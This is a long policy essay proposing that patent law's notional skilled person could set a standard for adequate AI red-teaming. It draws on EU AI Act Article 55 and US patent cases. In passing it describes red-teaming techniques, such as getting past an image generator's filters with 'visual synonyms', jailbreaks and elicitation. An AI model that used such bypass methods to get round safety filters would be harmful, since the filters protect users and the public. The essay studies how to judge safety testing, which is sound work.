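# Can a "person skilled in the art" standard define the competent AI red-teamer?

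## What AI red-teaming is and who judges whether it was good enough

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by acting as its adversary. A tester tries to make the system do something its developer does not want, such as explain how to build a weapon or give away private data, and records what worked. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a tabletop game, adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners later used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to probe the security of classified computer systems, and AI developers took the term from computer security. It soon entered government policy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) counts eight mentions in a US executive order of 2023, which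 defined the activity as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

In one example from *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), red-teamers got past the defences OpenAI had built to stop its image generator, DALL-E, from producing sexually explicit pictures. They used "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI then strengthened the defences before it released the system.

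Red-teaming is one kind of safety evaluation, which is any structured test of what an AI system can or will do that bears on harm. Not every safety evaluation involves trickery. Ahmad and colleagues also describe scientists who assessed how well OpenAI's o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. The aim was to learn what the models could do, whether or not anyone had to trick them into doing it.

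Such a test can easily understate what a model can do. Elicitation is meant to prevent this by getting the model to show the most it can do. Suppose a tester asks a model to find a security hole in a program and the model fails. The tester then supplies the tools a human expert would use, writes clearer instructions and allows twenty attempts, and the model succeeds. The first result reflected the tester's effort as much as the model's ability. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, reports that people often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. The confusion is understandable, since a useless answer may come from a model that will not help or one that cannot, and the tester has to work out which.

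### Finding, measuring and certifying

People also use the word "red-teaming" for jobs that succeed or fail in quite different ways. The oldest is finding flaws, where a single success is enough. A tester who gets a model to produce a forbidden picture has shown that the flaw exists, no matter who the tester was or how clumsy the method was.

Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, according to CSET. A tester who finds nothing may have tested a sound system or may not be very good. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that the model has a serious flaw, and *d* the chance that this tester would find the flaw if it were there. After a test that finds nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). Suppose, using invented numbers, that *p* is 30 percent and that *d* is 90 percent for a good tester and 20 percent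 for a poor one. A clean report from the good tester lowers the chance of a flaw to about 4 percent, while one from the poor tester lowers it only to about 26 percent, even though the two reports may be identical.

More recently, testers have also tried to measure how often a flaw appears. They run many attacks and publish the attack success rate, the fraction that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them. In their hypothetical example, a new jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals) scores 0.65 on a system where an older one scores 0.40. The higher score does not by itself show that the new jailbreak is better, because each rate only estimates an underlying probability. That probability has no definite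 value until somebody specifies what counts as success, how the harmful requests are distributed, and the conditions under which the attacker works, including resources and information. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately.

Differences in how testers count successes can be enough to make their attack success rates incomparable. An attack that works 5 percent of the time on a single try will work at least once in fifty independent tries with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Two teams could therefore publish 5 percent and 92 percent for the same attack on the same model without either making an error. Comparisons also need to account for the attacker's skill, because the rate amateurs achieve is weak evidence of what a professional would manage.

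A measured rate can't settle whether a system should be certified as safe enough, because someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable and for what use. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reality Check* that benchmarks, the fixed test sets developers use to compare models, help regulators and standards bodies set minimum thresholds but rarely define "adequate" performance for a given policy context. The public tends to mistake red-teaming for certification. CSET notes that a promise to red-team a model for safety is often taken as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

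An evaluation is adequate if it was good enough to support the safety decision that rested on it. Adequacy depends on how well the test was done, not on how safe the system is. A careless test of a harmless model is inadequate even though nobody gets hurt, and a careful test can be adequate even if it misses a flaw that no competent person would have found. Adequacy also depends on the decision. A week of probing might be enough for a trial with a hundred users but far too little for a worldwide release.

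### Who has to judge

In late 2026 the question falls to four kinds of judge, who come to it at different times and with different evidence.

The developer is the first to judge, deciding before release whether its tests justify releasing the model and with what safeguards. It has the fullest view of the evidence and the strongest interest in a favourable answer. It also shapes the evidence. In the campaigns that Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI's staff generally made the first decisions about which areas to test, and the company chose the outside testers and the version of the model they would see.

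An outside evaluator decides whether the evidence supports the developer's claims and what the evaluator is willing to vouch for. Demand for this work has grown fast, partly because of a White House accord in which leading companies promised to use outside auditors. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a story from the California news service CalMatters, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law in September 2026 that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit. California therefore provided for a registry of evaluators before deciding what counts as an adequate evaluation. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who backed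 both laws, also pointed out that evaluators work under contract to the companies they examine, and said some have told her they must be careful because they want those companies "to let us back in".

A regulator decides whether the developer has met its legal duties and what should happen if it has not. In the European Union this is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to the Commission, since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures against risk, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn, though it prefers to begin with technical discussions. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but few people are qualified to do so, as Christoph warned in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests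 for information on 24 August, with additional questions for the providers of the riskiest models, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews described the rules as facing their first enforcement test in the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

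A court is the last to judge the testing, after harm has occurred. It decides whether the developer is liable, which may depend on whether competent testing would have exposed the flaw. By then the court will know that the flaw was real, which the developer did not know. CSET discusses liability as a way to get companies to test more thoroughly, but acknowledges that the harm from AI outputs is hard to quantify and that companies need not reveal how they test. Another obstacle is that the threat of liability can only guide a developer who can estimate, before release, how much testing a court would later accept.

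### The duty in Article 55

The regulator can apply Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models, whose reach or foreseeable harms could significantly affect the EU market. Providers must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

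Article 55 does not say how good the tester has to be. It applies the phrase "state of the art" to protocols and tools. On a literal reading, a provider could buy the newest tools, follow the newest protocol and staff the exercise with people who have never broken a model. A lawyer might reply that a proper protocol specifies who may carry it out, so a test by novices would not comply with it. That seems a fair reading, but the standard of competence would then come from the protocol, and Article 55 does not name a protocol. The stated purpose does not help much either, because a poor tester can sincerely look for systemic risks.

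The surrounding provisions do not fill this gap. The European Commission's text of *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows testing by internal or independent external testers "as appropriate", but does not specify how skilled they must be. Under the second paragraph of Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice until a European standard appears, and a provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The article does not define "adequate". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 55 unchanged. It requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether the codes of practice are adequate, but assessing a code is very different from assessing one company's test of one model.

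The AI Office is still collecting opinions on evaluators' qualifications. On 27 November 2026 it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on embedded evaluation, in which independent outsiders get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The office had already discussed baseline qualifications for external evaluators at an earlier workshop. It is now asking which further qualifications embedded evaluators should have, and who could grade them.

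### The missing criteria

The legislators could hardly have copied a standard of competence from the profession, because it had none. The best-known evidence is a 2024 study by Feffer and colleagues. They examined six publicly documented exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and two versions of Claude and a mass event at the hacker conference DEF CON, and also surveyed the research literature. The exercises differed in purpose, the version of the model tested, the testers and their resources, and what happened afterwards. The choice of testers affected the results. Crowdsourced testers under time pressure kept returning to areas where harmful output was easy to get, so harder areas might go wholly untested. Subject-matter experts, who had fewer time limits, explored different risks in more detail.

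Feffer and colleagues concluded that there was no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of AI red-teaming, and that presenting it as the answer to every safety concern verged on "security theater". To address this, they drew up questions for organisers, including what the criteria were for choosing team members, whether the team's resources realistically match the adversary's, and what the benchmark for success is. These are good questions, but a team could answer them all candidly and still be bad at red-teaming.

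Their evidence has limits, which they acknowledge. They studied only six cases, the models are now old, and companies may do better work in private than they disclose. Later literature mostly agrees with them, but not all of it is independent evidence. Majumdar and colleagues repeat the finding in almost the same words and cite earlier work, so their paper should not count as a second survey. CSET's report is stronger independent evidence. It draws on a December 2024 workshop where people from universities, government and industry acknowledged that red-teaming had no best practices. CSET adds that it would be extremely valuable to be able to say that one system had been red-teamed well compared with another, which amounts to wanting a measure of adequacy.

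*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI red-teaming with computer security, where a red team and its host agree in advance on scope, threat model, rules and legal limits, and finds that AI red teams often lack explicit mechanisms of accountability. Agreed rules would let a judge check whether the testers did what they had promised, but not whether the promise was ambitious enough. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds no "coherent theoretical foundation" in the field but sees a common aim in existing practice, which is to cover a system's whole "harm surface". That looks more like a criterion, but nobody has a complete map of the surface, and ticking off "biological weapons" on a list doesn't show how hard or how cleverly anyone tried.

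Chouldechova and colleagues go furthest because they set out what testers must specify before a success rate means anything, and they grant that some studies already do part of this. That is real progress since 2024. But their scheme requires testers to specify the attacker's conditions without giving a rule for choosing them. A team could specify an unmotivated amateur or an experienced professional, and the resulting success rate could be valid for either. Measurement theory does not settle which attacker the safety decision calls for, because that is a question about competence.

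Patent law faced a similar problem long ago. Its solution was to judge whether an invention would have been obvious to an imagined worker of ordinary skill in the field. Could an imagined competent tester, with stated knowledge, ability and resources, provide the standard that AI red-teaming lacks?

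## How patent law uses a notional skilled person

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. The public accepts this in the hope of getting inventions it would otherwise have waited for or never seen. It gets a poor bargain when the invention was coming anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co. of Kansas City* (1966), the leading case on the subject, Justice Clark described the problem as weeding out inventions that would have appeared without the inducement of a patent. He quoted Thomas Jefferson, who sat on the first U.S. patent board and found it hard to say which things were worth "the embarrassment of an exclusive patent" to the public.

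An invention must be more than new to earn a patent. Jefferson's board had a rule that a mere change of shape was not enough, so a square bucket would not qualify even if nobody had made one before. The law therefore needs a way to measure how far an invention goes beyond what people already had, and that depends on the skill of the person making the step. A judge with no engineering training may be impressed by a routine adjustment, while the best scientist in the field may find a real advance trivial. The inventor is not a good guide either, because they have already made the step. Patent law instead uses an imagined worker of ordinary skill, known as the skilled person. Nobody has to produce a real person who fits the description. Experts testify about the field, and the judge works out what the imagined worker would have made of the invention.

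### From the doorknob to section 103

The test goes back to *Hotchkiss v. Greenwood*, a case from the U.S. Supreme Court's December 1850 term. Three men had patented doorknobs made of clay or porcelain. Each knob had a cavity wider at the bottom than at the mouth, and the maker poured in molten metal, which hardened and held the shank in place. Manufacturers already fastened metal knobs this way, and clay knobs already existed, so only the combination was new.

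The patentees wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that the patent was valid if joining clay to metal took skill and thought and the resulting knob was better and cheaper than older ones. But the judge told the jury that the patent was void if the job needed no more skill than that of "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business". The Supreme Court agreed, and Justice Nelson called the knob "the work of the skilful mechanic, not that of the inventor". He accepted that it might well be better and cheaper, but attributed this to the clay, which the patentees had not invented.

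Justice Woodbury dissented. He argued that an invention deserved a patent if it was new, better and cheaper, however little skill it took, because some valuable discoveries are accidents and still benefit the public. He also warned that the mechanic test was open to "great looseness or uncertainty in practice". Woodbury's own test is easier to apply, since anyone can compare the price of two doorknobs. But it would have rewarded whoever first tried a better material in an old design, which competent tradesmen do without a patent to encourage them.

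His warning was a good one, though. Over the following century, lawyers reduced the mechanic test to whether a thing showed "invention", a word that the U.S. Supreme Court admitted in 1891 it could not usefully define. In 1941 the Court wrote that a new device must reveal a "flash of creative genius", and some lower courts read this as a test of the inventor's state of mind. In 1950 the Court conceded that it had never offered a precise and comprehensive test for patents that combine old parts.

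Section 103 of the Patent Act of 1952 bars a patent if the invention as a whole would have been obvious, at the time the inventor made it, "to a person having ordinary skill in the art". ("Art" here means a technical field.) The section also makes the manner of invention irrelevant, so the law treats years of work and a sudden insight alike. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Graham* that Congress had written the *Hotchkiss* rule into statute without raising or lowering the standard. The new wording still helped, because a witness can describe what workers in the trade knew and could do, whereas nobody can offer evidence that a doorknob has a quality called invention.

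### The *Graham* inquiry

*Graham* also set the order of a court's analysis. The court first determines the prior art, which is everything already disclosed in the field at the relevant date, however obscure. It then identifies the differences between the prior art and the claimed invention, and determines the level of ordinary skill in the field. From these facts, it decides whether the differences would have been obvious to a person of that skill. That is a question of law, so an expert's bare opinion that an invention was not obvious does not bind the judge.

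The lead case was about a plow clamp, but the steps are easier to follow in a companion case that the Court decided in the same opinion, about a spray pump for insecticide bottles. Cook Chemical owned Baxter Scoggin's patent on a pump with a plastic overcap that held the plunger down and kept the bottle from leaking during shipping.

The prior art included three patents. Lohse's 1938 sprayer had an overcap that did the same job as Scoggin's, with a gasket resting on the container's own cap. Mellon's 1952 design had its seal above the screw threads. Livingstone's 1953 cap sealed above the threads without a gasket, but it was made for pouring spouts. Cook Chemical objected that pouring spouts were a different field. The Court replied that Scoggin's problem was how to close a container, which was not specific to insecticide.

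As for the differences, Scoggin had narrowed the claims to get them past the patent examiner, and could now rely on only two features: a rib in place of a gasket, and a slight gap between the overcap and the container's cap. Livingstone's patent showed how to do without a gasket, and the gap was plainly visible on the same device. The Court found the invention obvious.

Justice Clark never described the skilled person's training or experience, either for sprayers or for plows. He went straight from the differences between the invention and the prior art to what such a person would have seen. A judge can perhaps skip that description when the technology is as simple as a plastic cap, but leaving it out would be a serious gap in a case about chemistry.

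Courts can also consider less technical evidence, which lawyers call secondary considerations: whether the invention sold well, whether the industry had long wanted it, and whether others had tried and failed. Judges can assess such facts more easily than engineering, and the facts offer some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a thing more foreseeable once its outcome is known. Cook Chemical had evidence of all three. A rival, Calmar, had worked on the problem for years without full success. The Court was not persuaded, because the differences were tiny and because failures before Livingstone's patent appeared in 1953 could not show what was obvious after it. Apparently nobody in the trade had looked up Livingstone's patent, but this did not matter, because a search would have found it and the law treats the skilled person as having made that search.

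### Fixing the level of skill

The usual starting point is a list in the Federal Circuit's *Environmental Designs, Ltd. v. Union Oil Company of California* (1983), a decision of the US appeals court that hears patent cases. A court may consider six factors:

1. the inventor's educational level;
2. the type of problems that people in the field meet;
3. the solutions they already have;
4. how rapidly innovations arrive;
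5. how sophisticated the technology is;
6. the educational level of active workers in the field.

Not every factor will be present in every case, and one may outweigh the rest. The Federal Circuit added that courts must test the invention against the ordinary skill in its field, not against that of a judge, a layman, a specialist in a remote subject or a genius.

The case concerned a process for removing sulfur from waste gas. An existing process removed about 97 percent of it, and the new one brought the total to at least 99.5 percent by converting several sulfur compounds into a single compound that was easier to remove. The trial judge never specified a level of skill, and did not need to, because both sides agreed that their expert witnesses, chemists with extensive backgrounds in sulfur, were persons of ordinary skill. Ordinary skill means what is ordinary among the people who do the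 work, so the standard can be demanding in some fields, where they are all highly trained.

The same two chemists supplied some of the best evidence for the patent. Before they learned of the new process, each had thought that converting the sulfur compounds in this way would not adequately solve the problem. It is hard to call an idea obvious when the real people who most resembled the notional skilled person thought it was a bad one. The secondary evidence had real weight here, unlike in the sprayer case, and the court upheld the patent.

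The inventor's own education is an odd item on the list, since the test is not supposed to depend on whether the inventor is a prodigy or an amateur. The *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for its examiners, follow a later Federal Circuit case and list only the other five. They also cite a 1988 appeal in which an examiner had defined the skilled person as a doctorate-level engineer or scientist who spent at least forty hours a week on semiconductor research or development. The Office's appeal board rejected the definition, holding that credentials could not define the hypothetical person and that the evidence did not show that the work called for a doctorate.

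The factors direct a judge to the relevant facts but don't include a method for inferring a level of skill from them. Meara (2002), in *Just Who Is the Person Having Ordinary Skill in the Art?*, complained of "remarkably little guidance" on the point, and Mandel, in *The Non-Obvious Problem*, counts the undefined baseline of skill among the main reasons why the whole standard is indeterminate. The complaint seems right. Rapid innovation, for example, might show that ordinary workers in a field are very capable, or that a few exceptional people are driving the progress.

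### The pedal and the sensor

The fullest modern example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). In older cars, the accelerator pedal pulls a cable that opens the throttle. In the 1990s, manufacturers increasingly used computers to control the throttle, which required an electronic sensor to detect the pedal's position. Inventors had also designed pedals that shorter drivers could move closer. Steven Engelgau's patent covered an adjustable pedal with an electronic sensor attached at a pivot that stays fixed while the driver adjusts the pedal. Teleflex, which held the exclusive licence, sued KSR, a rival that had added an off-the-shelf sensor to its own adjustable pedal for General Motors trucks.

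Engelgau swore to having made the invention on 14 February 1998. By then the prior art included the following.

| Earlier work | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Asano patent | An adjustable pedal with a pivot that stays fixed |
| '936 patent | Sensing the pedal's position at the pedal, on a pivot, and not in the engine |
| Smith patent | Mounting the sensor on a fixed part of the assembly, so that its wires do not chafe |
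| Rixon patent | An adjustable pedal with the sensor in the footpad, where the wires did chafe |
| '068 patent and Chevrolet trucks | Ready-made sensors that fit various pedals |

The trial court had set the level of skill at "an undergraduate degree in mechanical engineering (or an equivalent amount of industry experience)", plus familiarity with pedal control systems. The Supreme Court adopted this level and asked what such a designer would have done in the market of the time. Computer-controlled throttles were becoming standard, so a designer had good reason to upgrade existing pedals, including Asano's, by adding a sensor. The '936 patent taught putting the sensor on the pedal, and Smith taught putting it on the support structure rather than the footpad. The wires in Rixon's design were prone to wear, which gave the designer a reason to choose a part that does not move. The most obvious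 fixed part from which a sensor can read the pedal's position is a pivot, and putting the sensor there on Asano's pedal would have produced what Engelgau patented.

The Federal Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion. It required some teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led a skilled person to combine the earlier pieces, and it found none because Asano had been trying to solve a different problem, how to keep the force needed to press the pedal constant. The Supreme Court thought this made the skilled person too literal-minded, and described them instead as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton". It reasoned that familiar things have uses beyond the ones their designers had in mind, and that a skilled person can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. Where the market wants a problem solved and there is a finite number of identified, predictable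 solutions, a skilled person will try them.

The Court illustrated the limits of ordinary creativity with a case it had decided alongside *Graham*. An inventor named Adams had built a battery that used water instead of acid, despite warnings in the prior art that electrodes like his were risky. The Court had upheld the patent because, although the parts were old, the warnings discouraged combining them and the battery worked unexpectedly well. The pedal designer, by contrast, had combined parts in a way the prior art suggested.

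By loosening the Federal Circuit's test, the Court gave up some protection against hindsight. The step from Asano to the pivot looks easy to someone who already knows the result, and a rule that makes a judge identify a reason for each combination helps guard against that. The Court acknowledged the danger, and it avoided hindsight itself when it refused to dismiss Asano's pedal as clumsy merely because Engelgau's was neater. It also wanted courts to make their reasoning explicit, but it would not accept a rule that excluded common sense altogether. Dzeguze, in *The Devil in the Details*, calls the result an "unwarranted reinterpretation" of ordinary skill. The USPTO has since taken a sensible middle course. Based on later Federal Circuit decisions, it tells examiners that they may appeal to common sense but must support it with evidence and a reasoned explanation.

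### Field, knowledge, ability and date

The skilled person is built from several assumptions, and it helps to take them apart because each answers a different worry.

An invention's field determines whose ordinary skill counts and where to look for prior art. American examiners may also use material from outside that field if it is reasonably pertinent to the problem the inventor faced. For example, a pouring spout counted as prior art against a spray pump.

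Within that range, the law assumes the skilled person knows more than any real person could. No pedal designer has read every pedal patent, but the skilled person is treated as having done so. Part of the reason is that the public already owns what anyone has disclosed. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Graham* that Congress may not authorise patents that take existing knowledge out of the public domain. A forgotten patent is still existing knowledge. The assumption is also fairer between inventors, because if only the actual inventor's reading counted, inventors could improve their chances of a patent by reading less.

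Patent law presumes that the skilled person knows all the prior art, but it limits their ability. They can draw ordinary inferences and do routine experiments, but they lack the inventor's creativity. This limit is necessary because the inventor did arrive at the invention, so practically every invention would be obvious to someone with the same creativity and all the prior art. If the skilled person had no creativity at all, nothing would be obvious unless somebody had already written it down. No real person combines complete knowledge of the prior art with only moderate creativity, but the combination separates what the field already had from what the inventor added.

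The skilled person is presumed to know the prior art only up to a cutoff date. The 1952 Act set the cutoff at the time of invention, while the current section 103 uses the effective filing date, roughly when the inventor first applied for the patent. Evidence of the level of skill in the field can come from outside the prior art. According to the USPTO's guidelines, it may include a company's unpublished internal papers or the fact that someone else made the same invention at about the same time.

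### What a practitioner carries and what a library holds

European law distinguishes what the skilled person knows from what they can access. The European Patent Office (EPO)'s *Person skilled in the art*, part of its guidelines for examiners, describes a practitioner of average knowledge and ability who is aware of the field's common general knowledge and has access to everything in the state of the art, the European term for prior art. Common general knowledge is the smaller body of knowledge that practitioners ordinarily have or know where to look up. American examiners, by contrast, presume that the skilled person knew the relevant art.

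Suppose an old, little-read patent discloses a hinge, and an inventor later patents the same hinge with a common rust-proof coating. Someone challenging the later patent can start from the earlier one because it is prior art. The challenger doesn't have to explain why the skilled person would think of adding the coating, because it is common general knowledge. If the coating appeared only in an obscure paper, the challenger would have to explain why someone who had read the earlier patent would have looked for that paper.

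The boundary between the two therefore matters, and the EPO's *Common general knowledge of the skilled person* sets out how to draw it. Basic textbooks normally count as common general knowledge, and a broad survey article may, but a single patent or journal article normally does not. A fact is in a textbook because practitioners already knew it, so it must have become common general knowledge some time before the book came out. In fields too new to have textbooks, patents and scientific papers can count.

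Some of this knowledge is unwritten. An EPO board of appeal described it as part of the skilled person's "mental furniture", in a decision that the EPO's *Skilled person* summarises. If the other side disputes such knowledge, anyone who relies on it must prove it with documents or witnesses. This rule is workable, but it depends on finding practitioners who will testify about what everyone knew.

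British law also distinguishes the state of the art from common general knowledge. Under the Patents Act 1977, an invention must not be obvious to a skilled person in view of the state of the art, and NIPC Invention's *Common general knowledge* (2025) describes common general knowledge as what that person would call to mind. Fischer, in *Common General Knowledge in the Age of the Internet*, found that British decisions had extended common general knowledge to information that a skilled person does not remember but can easily find online, while the European Patent Office's boards apparently had not. The British approach looks closer to how people work, but it makes it harder to separate what a skilled person knows from what they would look up, because a good search engine makes so much easy to find.

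### Making the invention from the patent's text

Patent law also uses the skilled person to judge whether a patent explains the invention well enough. An inventor gets a patent in exchange for teaching the public how the invention works. The requirement to teach it adequately is called enablement in the United States and sufficiency in Europe. In *Environmental Designs*, the Federal Circuit said that the specification, the part of a patent that describes the invention, must be explicit and complete enough "to enable one skilled in the art to practice the invention".

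A court tests obviousness by asking whether the skilled person would have arrived at the invention without seeing the patent, and enablement by asking whether that person could make it work after reading the patent. The patent need not repeat what every practitioner knows (the common general knowledge), because the skilled person already knows it. Obscure prior art helps much less, so an inventor who leaves out a vital step can't rely on a forgotten paper that contains it, because the skilled person would have no reason to find the paper.

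Older American law also used different dates for the two tests. Courts judged obviousness as of the date of invention and enablement as of the date the application was filed. For Engelgau's pedal, those dates were 14 February 1998 and 26 January 1999, so the skilled person reading the patent had almost a year's more common knowledge than the skilled person designing the pedal without it. The current section 103 moved the date for obviousness to the effective filing date, so the two American dates now match.

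Patent law uses the same skilled person to judge obviousness and enablement, so a party can't argue for one level of skill on one issue and a different level on the other. A patent owner benefits from a less skilled person on obviousness, because the invention then seems less obvious, and from a more skilled person on enablement, because a sketchy description is then enough. A challenger benefits from the reverse. The USPTO gives an example from a 2020 case, in which a patent did not explain how to send users' locations and maps from a server to a phone. The Federal Circuit took this omission to suggest that a skilled person could already choose among the known methods, which made it hard for the patent's owner to argue that the choice was inventive.

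### When one person is not enough

Some inventions need more skills than any ordinary practitioner has. An implant that measures blood sugar and sends the readings to a phone takes chemistry, electronics, software and medicine. A single person competent in all four would be exceptional, and the standard is meant to exclude exceptional ability. Patent law therefore allows the skilled person to be a team, whose members each have ordinary skill in their own subject and can consult one another.

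Deciding who belongs to the team is difficult. If it includes a specialist in radio antennas, an antenna-based solution may look obvious, even though the clever part was realising that the problem had anything to do with antennas. xepc.eu's *GL-PCT G VII 3 Person skilled in the art* reproduces the EPO's guidelines on a related case, in which one practitioner needs outside help. Under these guidelines, if the problem would prompt the skilled person to look in another technical field, the specialist in that field is the right person to solve it. The same reasoning ought to apply to teams. A court should choose the members by looking at the problem as it stood on the relevant date, before anyone knew which specialist would have the answer.

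## What a skilled red-teamer standard would say

AI red-teaming could have its own hypothetical skilled person, although no author appears to have proposed borrowing one from patent law. Most writing on AI and the skilled person is about how AI affects patents. Perritt's *Flash of Inspiration* (2026) considers whether every invention becomes obvious once the skilled person can use generative AI, and Ni's *The Struggling Hypothetical* (2026) addresses a related worry about drug discovery. The closest proposal is *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), which borrows the reasonable person from accident law and applies the standard to how AI systems behave, not to how well people test them.

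The notional red-teamer is an imagined competent tester whose knowledge, ability and resources set the standard for an adequate evaluation. To define her, a judge has to specify her field, her knowledge and ability, the relevant date, and the access, time and money she has. Patent law has a method for all of these except access, time and money, on which it offers very little.

### What patent law supplies

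The red-teamer's field determines whose skill counts as ordinary. Computer-security red teams have decades of practice in breaking into systems, while AI red teams know how to manipulate models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* draws on a review of 69 papers about security red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the security papers reported a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a team exploiting the ordinary software around the model. A real attacker would target whichever of the two was weaker. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* concludes that AI red-teaming should become a branch of security red-teaming, while critics reply that this would force the wrong structure on a young field.

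A judge can avoid that dispute by choosing the field to match the system being tested. For a chatbot connected to a customer database, the notional red-teamer has ordinary skill in both chatbots and databases, or is a team whose members have those skills between them. As in patent law, the judge should choose the team's members without hindsight, so a language flaw discovered later is not a reason to add a linguist.

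The skilled red-teamer has the common general knowledge of red-teaming and can search for the rest. By autumn 2026 that knowledge arguably included the warning that a model that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages. In January, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) described tests by government institutes of AI agents in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In March, *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, warned that a model that is 90 percent safe in English may comply with 45 to 65 percent of harmful requests in those languages. In October, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that English results do not predict safety in other languages, and that one model failed most often in English. A single paper is not normally part of common general knowledge, but practitioners can hardly call a warning obscure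 when several groups have published much the same one and government institutes already test for the problem.

The skilled red-teamer has ordinary ability, which includes some creativity, as it did for the pedal designer in *KSR*. She can adapt a published attack to a new system, combine two attacks, or follow up an odd reply, but she does not invent a new class of attack. She uses automated tools because ordinary testers do. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, accepts recent findings that such tools beat human testers on standard benchmarks, but points out that a benchmark's list of harms limits the search. Neither a person nor a machine working within that list will find a harm it omits, so ordinary skill should include asking what the list leaves out.

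The skilled red-teamer's reference date is the day of the safety decision, usually the day the developer approves release. She does not know about a new jailbreak published a week later.

### Access, time and money

Patent law hardly limits the skilled person's resources. For enablement, courts consider whether making the invention work would take an unreasonable amount of experimentation, but they do not set a budget or a deadline. A red-teamer standard needs both, because with unlimited time the hypothetical red-teamer would eventually find almost anything, and no real evaluation could match her.

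Access matters just as much. Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions of a system that a developer might give to red-teamers: an early model without safeguards, one with some safeguards, one with all of them, and the released product. Testing the early model can show what the system is capable of without safeguards, but not how safe the product will be. Testing the released product shows exactly what users face, but only after they have been exposed to any flaws it finds.

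The judge could give the notional red-teamer either the resources that the evaluators actually had or the resources that the decision called for. It seems best to use the first to judge the evaluators' work and the second to judge whether the testing was adequate, since adequacy depends on the decision. Using the evaluators' actual resources is fair to them, but if that were the only test, a developer could lower the standard by allowing them two days and a restricted interface. A contractor who does excellent work in two days has done nothing wrong, but the developer may still have been wrong to release the system on the strength of that work.

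Someone still has to say how much testing the decision required. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) bases this on what the attacker could do. Its red-teamers stand in for novices who want to misuse an AI assistant, so they may use anything such novices could get, including other AI models, black markets and a cash budget. They may also submit as many attempts as they like, within a reasonable rate limit, and learn the score of each. This method is sensible when the threat is clear. It shifts the argument from how long to test to which attackers the developer should worry about, which is at least easier to discuss.

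### Three tests

*Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* points out that patent law uses the skilled person to judge whether a reader can tell what a patent covers, as well as to judge obviousness and enablement. The notional red-teamer could likewise be used in three tests.

The conduct test is whether the evaluators did what a skilled red-teamer would have done. A different approach also passes if competent testers would regard it as at least as good. This test has no close counterpart in patent law, where it doesn't matter how an invention was made, and is more like the law of negligence.

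The discovery test is whether a skilled red-teamer would have found the flaw that the evaluators missed. It corresponds to obviousness in patent law and carries the same risk of hindsight bias, so the judge has to imagine the red-teamer facing the system without knowing about the incident. Nobody can apply the test until a flaw is known, so it can help a court or a regulator investigating an incident, but not a developer deciding whether to release a system.

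The reporting test is whether she could repeat the evaluation from its published account. It corresponds to enablement, and the account can likewise leave out what every practitioner knows. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what the account should contain. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's scores, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results.

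The criteria on elicitation come closest to the reporting test. A developer must at least state how it prompted the model, how it sampled the answers, and what tools the model had. For full credit, it must describe these in detail and give the limits on computing time or length. It must also identify the model version and the active safeguards. For full credit, it must add how hard the testers tried to get round those safeguards. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can give them to an independent body that vouches for them.

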